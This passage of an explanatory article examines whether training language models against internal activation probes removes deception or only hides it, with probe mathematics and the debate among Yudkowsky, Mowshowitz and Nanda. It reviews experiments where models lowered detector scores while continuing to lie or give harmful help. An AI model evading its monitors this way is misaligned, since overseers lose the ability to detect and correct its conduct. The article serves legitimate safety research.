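# Training a model against an internal detector: does its thinking change, or only what the detector reads?

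## What is training against an internal detector, and what can it change?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. An internal detector is a simple classifier that can often identify a deceptive answer or a harmful request from these activations. Developers usually use detectors to monitor a model after it has been trained. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that look for cyberattack requests among the prompts sent to Gemini, Google's main language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having another language model read the same prompts.

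In training against an internal detector, the developer also uses the detector's verdict to train the model, so that the model does less of whatever the detector flags. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) uses a general name for this practice in its title. Interpretability is the study of what networks compute inside.

Developers have a practical reason to train against an internal detector, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one and paying raters to check every answer properly is expensive. If the model's activations already carry the information that an answer is false, a detector can read it with little extra computation. But training only pushes the detector's score down, and a lower score may mean either that the model has stopped the conduct or that the conduct continues and the detector no longer picks it up.

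### Activations and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer takes its input from a running total, the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all previous layers, and adds its own output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own, so a snapshot taken halfway up the stack holds much of what the earlier layers have computed and passed on. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for different layers to store different information in different parts of it.

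The commonest internal detector is a linear probe. Let h be the residual stream at one layer and one token, a vector of d numbers. The probe consists of d weights, w, and one further number, b, and it computes

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so that the score looks like a probability. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h lies along that direction. Two activation vectors can differ in all the directions perpendicular to w, of which a large model has thousands, and still get the same score. The readout is the score together with the part of the activations that determines it.

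To fit a probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels (1 for deceptive, 0 for honest), runs the model on each, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b to make the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The usual measure of mismatch is cross-entropy, which is −log(score) for a deceptive text and −log(1 − score) for an honest one, so confident mistakes increase it heavily. The language model does not change during this process. Because a text has many tokens, the researcher also has to choose which ones to use. The plain linear probe that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline averages over all tokens of a prompt at a middle layer. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, use only the last token, also at the middle layer. They fitted their lie detector on 5% of a set of 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful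 answer with a deceptive one that the preceding text directly contradicts.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that a probe can support. If the probe predicts a concept across many contexts, the activations contain information about that concept. The stronger claim is that the model uses this information to produce its behaviour, and testing it requires altering the representation to see whether the behaviour changes. A probe that has passed only the first test may be tracking something that tends to accompany lying, rather than the lying itself. For instance, Cundy and Gleave's detector relied partly on the syntax of the answer. If the score from such a probe is used in training, the model could change the accompanying feature and still lie.

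### How good is a detector?

To flag cases using a detector's scores, someone has to pick a threshold above which a case is flagged. Suppose a probe for cheating scores nine programs written by a model. The four that cheat get 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five honest ones get 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cheating programs that the probe flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest programs that it flags.

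| Threshold | Cheating programs flagged (TPR) | Honest programs flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Lowering a probe's threshold can catch more bad cases, but it can also flag more good ones by mistake. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. In this example, the cheating program scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe would get 1.

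Real detectors can do much better than this toy example. Cundy and Gleave cite earlier probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. The threshold still matters a lot. Their own detector caught about 35% of lies at a false positive rate of zero, and 99.8% at a rate of 25%. False alarms are expensive and annoying, so a company has an incentive to set the threshold high and accept that the detector will miss some lies.

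These figures all describe how a detector performs on a particular kind of text before anyone has trained against it. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted on short prompts did badly on long ones, and retraining the model is a bigger change than lengthening the prompt. After training, the model's texts and activations may both differ from anything in the data used to fit the probe, so a score can fall just because the probe no longer fits the model.

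High accuracy also does not guarantee that the score is useful for training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write practice tasks and grades them with a probe, notes that a probe can classify held-out examples well but still give nearly the same reward to every task the current model produces. Reinforcement learning works by comparing better samples with worse ones, so the model learns almost nothing if they all score alike.

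### How a verdict enters training

The most direct method is to add the probe's score as a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The developer differentiates through the probe, so that each weight in the model moves in the direction that lowers the score.

The score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model samples several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In this case, no derivative passes through the probe. Prasad and colleagues, of the interpretability company Goodfire, used this method to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models state as fact. Probes picked out doubtful claims in the answers of Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each claim, and other probes graded the result. With the probes still running alongside it, the trained system hallucinated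 58% less than the original model. Only about 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims initially; the rest came from the corrections and their effect on the text that followed. The result is good evidence that a probe can steer training towards something useful, but the evidence that the model itself became more truthful is weaker than the 58% figure suggests.

The reward probes in that experiment read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, rather than those of the model in training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* uses the same setup so that the model in training can raise its reward only by writing something different, not by shifting the activations that the probe reads.

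The remaining method is to use the detector to label the training data. Cundy and Gleave simulate a company with two kinds of rater: cheap ones, who prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless something alerts them, and expensive ones, who spot the lie. The detector decides which answers the expensive raters see. The resulting rewards are 2 for a lie the detector misses, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. The model then learns from preferences based on these rewards, either directly or through a reward model, a second network that predicts the raters' preferences and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. Although the detector is used only for labelling, it still shapes the model's incentives, which favour honesty over a detected lie but favour an undetected lie most.

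### Four things that can happen

Suppose a model is learning to program by passing tests. It has to write a function that returns the n-th prime number, and it can see that the tests check only n = 5 and n = 10. An honest solution computes primes, while a cheating one returns 11 when n is 5 and 29 when n is 10, and doesn't work for any other n. A probe for deception gives the cheating solution a high score, so the developer trains the model to lower that score, and eventually it is low. The score could have fallen for several reasons, four of which are worth distinguishing. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a 2026 review of the experiments in this area, covers much the same range of possibilities.

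*The model stops cheating.* This is the outcome the developer wanted. The model writes code that computes primes, and the score is low because there is no cheating to detect.

*The activations shift.* The model writes the same two-line cheat with the same comments, but its activations no longer lie far along the probe's direction. If the original model processed this text, the probe would still give it a high score. Whatever leads the trained model to cheat is intact, and training has changed only how it appears in the part of the residual stream that the probe reads.

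*The wording shifts.* The model still returns 11 and 29, but it surrounds the cheat with text that the probe scores as honest. The original model would also get a low score on this text, because the wording is enough to lower the score without any hidden change in the activations.

*The model comes to represent cheating as acceptable.* It returns 11 and 29, and internally represents this as a normal way to solve the task. A deception probe doesn't detect deception, and in a sense that reading is accurate, because the model no longer represents the cheat as deceptive.

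| Result | Does the model still cheat? | What changed | Is the probe wrong about deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops cheating | No | The conduct and the process behind it | No |
| Shifted activations | Yes | The encoding that the probe reads | Yes |
| Shifted wording | Yes | The text around the cheat | Yes |
| Cheating as acceptable | Yes | How the model classes its own conduct | No |

If "cognition" means the internal process that produces the behaviour, a model that has really stopped cheating has changed its cognition. Good conduct on the training tasks alone does not establish this, since the model might still cheat on tasks unlike them. If training only shifts the model's activations, the numbers inside it change, but it still arrives at the same cheat through the same considerations. If training only shifts its wording, the model still chooses to cheat. Both are readout shifts, in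 which the detector's score falls but the underlying behaviour continues.

The model that has come to class cheating as acceptable fits neither description well. Its score fell while its cheating continued, which looks like a readout shift. But something about its thinking did change, perhaps more deeply than in the other two failures. Before training, its activations differed between cheating and honest work along the direction for deception, and a developer could use that difference. After training, a better probe for deception would not help, because the model no longer represents the cheating as deception. The developer would need a probe for the conduct itself, in this case hard-coded answers, however the model classes them. This outcome can also occur without a detector. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* cites a case from ordinary reinforcement learning with no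 probe in the reward. So a developer who finds this outcome after training against a probe cannot assume that the probe caused it.

### Should anyone do this at all?

The best-known objection predates the experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made it in *AGI Ruin*, his long 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He summarized this as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Yudkowsky thus accepts that some of the training pressure has the effect the developer wants, but he doesn't say how much. His surrounding argument concerns systems far more capable than their makers, for which even a small share of undetected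 bad intent might be fatal.

In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called training a model against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". His rule is that developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on what the tools report about that method. He argues that people use these tools to detect misbehavior, and that training on them teaches the model to defeat them, so developers lose the ability to detect misbehavior when they most need it. *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique* notes that his article dealt specifically with the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Extending the rule to activations relies on the general form of his argument.

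The warning against training on a detector combines a prediction that the detector will stop working if developers train on it with a policy of holding some instrument back as an independent check. The policy makes sense even to someone unsure about the prediction, because without an independent check nobody could find out whether the prediction had come true. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* keeps the policy but drops the blanket ban. It allows any measure to serve as a training target, provided that other measures, uncorrelated with it, remain for validation. This rule is sensible, but its condition is hard to meet, since two probes on the same model may well share blind spots, and researchers do not yet know how strongly such measures correlate.

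Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied to the ban in 2026. He warned against an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning a standard applied to one practice but not to similar ones. All training, he argued, optimises some proxy for the behaviour people want. By convention, people accept this for outputs, object to it for the chain of thought, and rarely try it on internals. He saw no principled reason to rule out training on internals. Nobody had yet established whether it removes bad behaviour or hides it, and he wanted experiments to find out. He also doubted that there was much to lose for now, since he knew of no lie detector that he trusted.

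Ordinary training is partly comparable to training against a detector. A model that learns only from human ratings of its outputs learns to produce what raters approve of, and Cundy and Gleave start from the problem that raters reward answers that look correct, whether or not they are. Training on outputs alone therefore keeps internal detectors reliable, but it doesn't keep the model honest. Many reward models are also very similar to probes, since they are a linear readout on the last layer of a network, but a reward model normally reads its own activations rather than those of the model being trained.

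The comparison is weaker on what a developer can still check after training. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought and the activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing deeper to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many things. If training spoils linear probes, more complex probes may still work, and if it spoils the probe for one concept, probes for others may survive. He was more worried about developers who repeatedly refit the probe during training, since that pushes the model to become unreadable to linear probes in general, whereas training against a single frozen probe may leave the information where a new probe can find it.

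Yudkowsky and Nanda disagree less than the slogans suggest. Yudkowsky's sentence is compatible with some of the pressure producing better thoughts, and Nanda accepts that some of it may break the detector. They leave open how much of the pressure has each effect and under what conditions, and the early evidence favours treating this as an empirical question. In one set of experiments, Cundy and Gleave used the same reinforcement learning algorithm throughout and got either honest models or models that lied without setting off the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and how closely they held the model to its starting point.

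## Why might a gradient through the probe change only what the probe reads?

A penalty on a linear probe's score depends on a single number computed from thousands of activations. Only a small part of the activation vector has to change to lower that number, which is one reason to expect that training might change only what the probe reads.

### The gradient of the penalty

Let L_task be the loss the developer already uses, for example one that rewards programs for passing tests, and let λ be a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. The total loss is

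L = L_task + λ·σ(w·h + b).

Write z for w·h + b, the number that enters the sigmoid, also known as the logit. The derivative of σ(z) with respect to z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and the derivative of z with respect to h is simply w. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂h = ∂L_task/∂h + λ·σ(z)(1 − σ(z))·w.

The penalty's gradient with respect to h is a positive number times w. Training moves against the gradient, so the penalty pushes h along −w for every text, whether the model is cheating or just discussing cheating, and only the strength of the push varies. The penalty's gradient is zero in every direction perpendicular to w.

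The residual stream of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 dimensions. Suppose that h has length 100 and w has length 2, and that a cheating program has a logit of +3, which means a score of 0.95. Training has to lower the logit to −3, a score of 0.05. Moving h one unit along −w lowers the logit by 2, so a shift of 3 units is enough. That is 3% of the length of h, and it turns the vector by less than two degrees. This is the shortest shift that works, because a step in any other direction lowers the logit by less per unit. The shift leaves h unchanged in the 4,095 directions perpendicular to w, so if whatever makes the model hard-code its answers lies in those directions, it is unchanged too.

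Training cannot edit h directly, though. It can only change the weights that produce h. The same weights produce h for every token, and changing them usually moves h in several directions at once, so a real training step does not shift activations purely along w. The movement in other directions is a by-product that doesn't affect the penalty, and L_task counteracts it wherever it makes the model worse at the task. The penalty also sends no gradient to the layers above the probe, because they play no part in computing h. Those layers turn h into the next word, and only L_task trains them.

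The factor σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) equals 0.25 when the logit z is 0, about 0.045 at +3, and about 0.00005 at +10, so a case that the probe flags very confidently gets almost no push. A developer can avoid this by using a hinge loss, max(0, 1 + z), which pushes at full strength until the logit drops below −1 and then stops. This changes the size of the push but not its direction, which is still −w.

### One shift for every activation

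The direction is the same for every text, so one change to the model can lower the penalty on all of them. Suppose an early layer learns to add a constant vector, 1.5 units long and pointing along −w, to the residual stream. If the probe stays the same, every logit falls by 3. The nine programs from the earlier example would then score as follows.

| Program | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
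| Cheating | 0.95 | 0.486 |
| Cheating | 0.80 | 0.166 |
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.104 |
| Cheating | 0.60 | 0.069 |
| Honest | 0.40 | 0.032 |
| Cheating | 0.30 | 0.021 |
| Honest | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| Honest | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Honest | 0.05 | 0.003 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the probe used to flag three cheating programs and one honest one. Now it flags none, and the average score has dropped from 0.46 to 0.10. The nine programs are still in the same order, so a cheating program still outscores an honest one in 17 of 20 pairs, and the AUROC is still 0.85. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing sensitive attributes from image data, gives the general rule that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes the AUROC. Lowering the threshold to 0.047 would bring back the old verdicts, but a developer who watches only the penalty would call the training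 a success.

Something very similar happens in practice. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments on two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which never learned to refuse, and a modified Llama 3 8B Instruct that can no longer refuse. The researchers fitted a linear probe on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers. They then trained each model to lower the probe's hinge loss on its own answers to both harmful and benign prompts, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary instructions.

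With the probe frozen, its loss went to zero, but the models kept giving harmful help. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which grades the usable harmful content of an answer from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. Frozen nonlinear probes did no better. Plots of Llama's activations over the first five training steps show harmful and benign activations shifting together along −w until the harmful ones lie on the safe side of the probe's boundary. The two groups remain separable throughout. A new linear probe fitted after training reached an AUROC of 0.90 on Llama and 0.88 on Mistral, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 on the original models. The loss makes this shift easy because it never penalises a benign activation for moving further in the safe direction.

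Activations can also change a lot without making a probe fail. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studies probes for harmful prompts after distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Distillation rotated the representations, yet probes fitted on the base model still worked on the distilled models. That training did not optimize against the probe, whereas the gradient in the frozen-probe experiment targeted the one direction that determines the probe's score.

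### When the same shift changes the behaviour

The argument so far assumes that nothing later in the network depends on how far h lies along w, which may be false. Suppose a later layer makes a hard-coded answer more likely the larger w·h is. Then moving h three units along −w makes the model cheat less without any other change. To a first approximation, the probability of cheating changes by the length of the shift times the slope of that probability along w. The shift therefore lowers only the probe's score if the slope is zero, but also reduces cheating if the slope is steep, at least at first.

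The effect may not last, because the model is still being trained on L_task. If cheating earns reward, the gradient of L_task has a component along w that opposes the penalty. The layers above the probe can also adapt, since the penalty's gradient doesn't reach them. One of them could learn to add the missing three units back, or to produce the cheat at a lower value of w·h. So penalizing even a direction that drives the behaviour gives limited protection when the penalty uses one probe at one layer and the task still rewards the behaviour.

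The effect of training against a probe therefore depends a lot on whether the probe's direction causes the behaviour or only correlates with it. Probe fitting tends to favour directions that correlate cleanly with the behaviour, whether or not they cause it.

Suppose that the activations of cheating and honest programs differ on average by 4 units along a direction A and by 1 unit along a direction B. Along A, programs of the same kind vary widely, with a standard deviation of 4. Along B they barely vary, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Let Δμ be the vector from the average honest activation to the average cheating one, and let Σ be the covariance within each class. If both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, the best linear probe is

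w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

When A and B vary independently, the probe's weight on each is its mean difference divided by its variance. The weight on A is 4/16 = 0.25, and the weight on B is 1/0.0625 = 16, which is 64 times as large. A penalty on the probe's score therefore pushes activations 64 units along B for every unit along A. If A drives the cheating and B reflects a layout habit that accompanies it, nearly all of the push is along the layout direction.

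Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far apart these two kinds of direction are in real models. They built a continuous series of directions from a version of Σ⁻¹Δμ to Δμ, for truthfulness and for sentiment, in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They scored each direction as a probe, by its AUROC, and as a way to change the model's behaviour, by adding it to the activations. For a fair comparison, they allowed each direction the same amount of disruption on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for changing behaviour was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was.

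Probe directions may still affect behaviour, but there is usually another direction that affects it more. Sadeghi and Becker also computed their directions from a formula, and a probe trained in the ordinary way may find a different direction. Still, their result suggests that the most accurate probe does not give the direction with the most influence on behaviour. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that a classifier fitted to detect a concept can hardly avoid using features that merely correlate with it, so deleting whatever the classifier uses may delete the wrong thing.

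### Testing whether a direction matters

Two kinds of experiment can show whether a model uses a direction. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to h while the model runs and checks whether its behaviour changes. In ablation, the researcher removes the direction by replacing h with h − (ŵ·h)ŵ, where ŵ is w scaled to length 1, so that every text has a value of zero along w. Either experiment needs a comparison with random directions, because almost any damage to a network changes its behaviour.

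Refusal passes the ablation test. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that removing the refusal direction from the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct raised its StrongREJECT score on direct harmful requests from 0.09 to 0.76. A penalty that moved activations along that direction would almost certainly change what the model does, so a developer would want to be careful about the penalty's sign.

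The results for parts of speech are less clear-cut. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for erasing a concept from activations while changing them as little as possible. The researchers erased part-of-speech information from BERT, an older language model, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse it became at filling in missing words. The damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. If deception works similarly, a developer who puts the probe where it is most accurate may be reading a layer where the information has little effect on the model's output.

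The same researchers also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. That comparison is good evidence that the model relies on the information rather than just encoding it.

Some directions also seem to do nothing, even though a probe can read them perfectly. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls a representation "epiphenomenal" if it is present in the activations but has no causal connection to the outputs. A possible example comes from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), where a linear direction separated true from false without error. Adding up to 8.6% of the activations' typical length along this direction produced no consistent change in how often the model told the truth to a rival. For comparison, a 3% shift flipped the verdict in the worked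 example. But the model told the rival the truth in 0% of trials before the direction was added, so the experiment could only have detected an increase. A larger addition might also have had an effect.

These tests measure the model before training. A positive result is a reason to expect the first steps of training with a penalty to change behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about step 1,000, because by then the later layers may have stopped depending on that direction.

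### Retraining the probe as the model changes

A developer can undo a constant shift in the readout by refitting the probe. If the developer refits it on the same labelled texts, b rises by 3 and every score returns to its old value. Training then has to lower the score some other way.

A gradient through the probe could make the model stop cheating, or it could bring the activations of cheating and honest programs together along w, so that w no longer separates them. The next probe would then use a different direction, and training would remove the difference along that one too. How many times this can repeat depends on how many directions carry the information.

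Researchers ran into this problem years ago in work on concept erasure, which tries to remove information such as an author's race or gender from a network's internal representations. A developer who trains against a deception probe wants to remove the deception itself, and would much rather keep the information about it so that an auditor can use it to check the model later.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to judge the sentiment of tweets. They also trained an adversary, a classifier that predicted the race of each tweet's author from the network's internal vector. They passed the adversary's gradient back into the network with its sign reversed, so that the network learned to make the adversary fail. This is close to training against a probe that is continually updated. The adversary's accuracy fell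 to 49.0%, no better than chance.

Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier on its vectors, with the same architecture as the adversary and the same data. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on new tweets. Without an adversary in training, the figure had been 64.5%, so the training had removed a good part of the information, but far from all of it. The same gap appeared for gender and age. One likely reason is that an adversary trained alongside the network is always slightly out of date, because it has learned where the information was a few steps ago and the network has since changed. They tried bigger adversaries, a heavier penalty, several adversaries at once, and restarting the adversary from fresh weights every few rounds. Some of these helped, but none removed the information completely.

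So a detector used in training can perform no better than chance even if it is constantly updated and the information it is meant to detect is still in the model. To check whether that information remains, a developer needs to fit a new classifier after training has stopped.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed gender information from word vectors by exact deletion rather than by training a network against an adversary. They fitted a linear classifier to predict from a word's vector whether the word is stereotypically male or female. They then deleted the classifier's direction from every vector, as in ablation, and repeated the process with a new classifier fitted to what remained. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male from female words was 100% at the start and 49.3% after 35 rounds. They report that gender information in these vectors spans dozens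 to hundreds of directions, which suggests that a developer who keeps refitting a probe might have to do so many times.

### When does a linear probe run out of information?

The number of rounds depends partly on which direction each round deletes. In the example with directions A and B, the best probe has an AUROC of 0.998 and relies almost entirely on B. After the researcher deletes that probe's direction, a new probe can still use A and gets an AUROC of about 0.76. If the researcher instead deletes the direction of Δμ, the difference between the two class averages, the averages coincide and, with these distributions, every linear probe drops to 0.5 after one round.

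The same shortcut works on real data. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares one projection based on the class averages with the 35 rounds used by Ravfogel and colleagues. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less.

*LEACE* proves the general theorem behind this, which is that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Convex losses include the cross-entropy used to fit most probes.

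With two classes, a linear probe can achieve lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess exactly when the class means differ. By Jensen's inequality, for any linear predictor and any convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class mean. If the two means are equal, the predictor gives the same output at both, so it cannot do better than a constant. For the converse, let p be the share of bad cases and Δμ the difference between the class means. At the best constant guess, where w = 0, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to w is −p(1 − p)Δμ. Unless Δμ is zero, a small step along Δμ lowers the loss, so a linear probe beats the constant.

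A constant shift cannot hide a concept from a new linear probe, because it moves both means by the same amount and leaves the difference between them, Δμ, unchanged. To hide the concept from every linear probe at a layer, training has to bring the two means together in all 4,096 dimensions, which is a much bigger change than moving activations a few units along the probe's direction w.

Even then, the information may survive in a form that linear probes cannot use. Suppose honest programs lie near 0 on some axis, while half of the cheating programs lie at +5 and half at −5. The two groups have the same mean, so a trained linear probe does no better than guessing, but a probe that squares the value separates them. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

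Information can also survive within subgroups. Lies might score higher than true statements along some direction in coding tasks and lower in conversation. The averages would then cancel overall, but a probe fitted on coding alone would work well. He et al. tested four image models after erasing attributes such as those visible in photographs of faces. In all four, a linear classifier could still read the erased attribute among images that shared another label. An auditor who fits one probe to a mixture of all tasks could miss such information.

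*LEACE* leaves open whether a network would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly if gradient training pushed it to keep its class means equal. The answer matters a lot to a developer who refits a probe throughout training.

### Does repeated retraining make a model unreadable?

Neel Nanda worried that refitting pushes a model to become unreadable to linear probes in general. A probe that the developer refits every hundred steps can track the concept as the model's representation of it changes, so over many rounds the bad behaviour can persist only if no linear probe can find the concept any more. Nanda also expected refitting to make the training more effective, which he considered unfortunate because it gives developers a reason to refit.

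A commenter on his article disputed this. Training against a probe, the commenter said, could improve the behaviour, shift the representation so that a new probe can still read it, or shift it so that no new linear probe can. The commenter argued that a developer who accepts the risk of the third outcome when training against the first probe should accept it again after a refit. The risk would be about the same, because a representation that has so far shifted in ways a linear probe can follow will probably continue to do so. Nanda replied that the risks add up, and that enough rounds of refitting and further training would eventually stop probes from working.

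The commenter is right that one shift is weak evidence that the next will be worse. But the commenter also assumes that the odds are the same in every round, and Ravfogel and colleagues showed how they can change. Each of their deletions left less linear information for the next classifier, until nothing useful remained. Their method deletes information by design, though. A model under a penalty can also lower its score by changing its behavior, which doesn't require any information to disappear.

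The Zurich and Tübingen researchers tested refitting directly. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, they compared the frozen probe with one that they updated after every training step and with one that they fitted from scratch each time. The updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction, so by the end the original w had little to do with what they measured. (Part of that angle may come from the fitting, since in 4,096 dimensions many different directions can separate 1,500 answers about equally well.)

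With updated probes, the behaviour did change, and harmful help fell well below the level reached with a frozen probe. In a separate experiment on honesty, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes for dishonesty at 16 layers. Its honesty score, which measures how often it stayed consistent with its stated beliefs under pressure to lie, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and rose further with several. These results support Nanda's guess that refitting makes the method more effective.

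Nanda's fear that models will eventually become unreadable has not been borne out so far. After training against an updated linear probe, new linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, within 0.01 of the original models. For dishonesty in Qwen, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.98. The only warning sign was that refitting the probe from scratch made some later layers harder to read. But these runs lasted 50 training steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty, and the effect Nanda fears could take thousands of steps to appear.

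The choice of refitting data may explain why the information survived. The researchers refitted the probes on the same labelled answers each time, none of which the model in training had written, while the penalty applied to the model's own new answers. Shifting all its representations uniformly no longer helps the model, because the labelled answers shift too and refitting adjusts the probe to the shift. The model can still lower its score by representing harmful and benign text alike, or by writing different answers that it represents as it does benign ones. Writing different answers leaves the distinction between harmful and benign text intact, and the high AUROC of the new probes suggests that the model mostly did this.

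When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken fajitas. In a similar answer about a dessert, a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so the model seems to have kept the concept while writing about something else. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers, and a large share of answers were disrupted text, especially from Mistral, so some of the fall in harmfulness reflects damaged output rather than better behavior. The honesty results look sounder because Qwen's answers stayed coherent, and it challenged false premises or admitted things that the original model had concealed.

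Refitting the probe only on other people's text could still fail, because the model could learn to represent its own harmful answers differently from harmful text written by someone else. The probe would then track the wrong representation. The drop in harmful behaviour suggests that this did not happen on a large scale in 50 steps. In a longer run, a developer could guard against it by refitting on the model's latest answers, but someone would first have to label those answers correctly, and developers use a probe in large part to avoid that labelling.

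## Does it matter whether the verdict arrives as a gradient, a reward or a label?

A penalty on the probe's score pushes activations along −w because training differentiates the score with respect to the model's weights. Reinforcement learning uses the same score as a reward without differentiating it, so there is no direct push along −w, but the model may still learn to evade the probe in other ways.

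### What the policy gradient leaves out

Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes the answer y to some prompt, and let R(y) be the reward for that answer. The developer wants to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of π_θ(y)·R(y) over all possible answers. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and the derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

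∇E[R] = E[R(y)·∇log π_θ(y)].

This is the policy gradient. In practice the model samples some answers, the developer scores them, and training pushes the log-probability of each answer up or down in proportion to its score. R(y) is just a number, so the update has the same form whether the score comes from a unit test, a person or a probe.

Most current work on language models uses a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) sets out step by step. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt. Each answer's advantage, which replaces R(y) in the formula, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

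A probe complicates this, because its score depends on the activations and so on θ. Suppose the reward is R(y) − λ·s_θ(y), where s_θ(y) is the probe's score on the trained model's own activations. The exact gradient of the expected reward then has two parts:

E[(R(y) − λ·s_θ(y))·∇log π_θ(y)] − λ·E[∇s_θ(y)].

The part after the minus sign is the gradient through the probe, and it pushes along −w. Policy-gradient training computes only the part before the minus sign. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* describes a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues that the standard methods, which reward each answer with a single number, never backpropagate through the probe.

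At any given training step, the same text always produces the same activations, so two answers to a prompt can get different scores only if their wording differs. Training can therefore reward the model for wording a cheat differently, but not for shifting the activations while the words stay the same.

### The selection argument in numbers

In 2026, supporters of using probes in training argued that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens some of the things a model already does at the expense of others. If the probe is accurate, they reasoned, the model behaved well in nearly all the answers the probe doesn't flag, so training reinforces almost only good behaviour.

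Suppose a model writes 32 programs and 16 of them cheat. A probe flags 95% of cheating programs and 5% of honest ones. On average, it misses 0.8 cheating programs and leaves 15.2 honest ones unflagged, so the odds that an unflagged program cheats are 1 to 19.

Following these odds over many steps requires an update rule, such as the natural policy gradient, a variant of the policy gradient that corrects for how weights map to probabilities. For a simple table of options, it multiplies each option's probability by e^(η × value), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives this form of the rule, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies it with multiplicative weights, an older algorithm for learning which option is best. In a language model, unlike a table, changing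 the probability of one answer changes others too, but the rule still shows the direction in which training pushes the probabilities.

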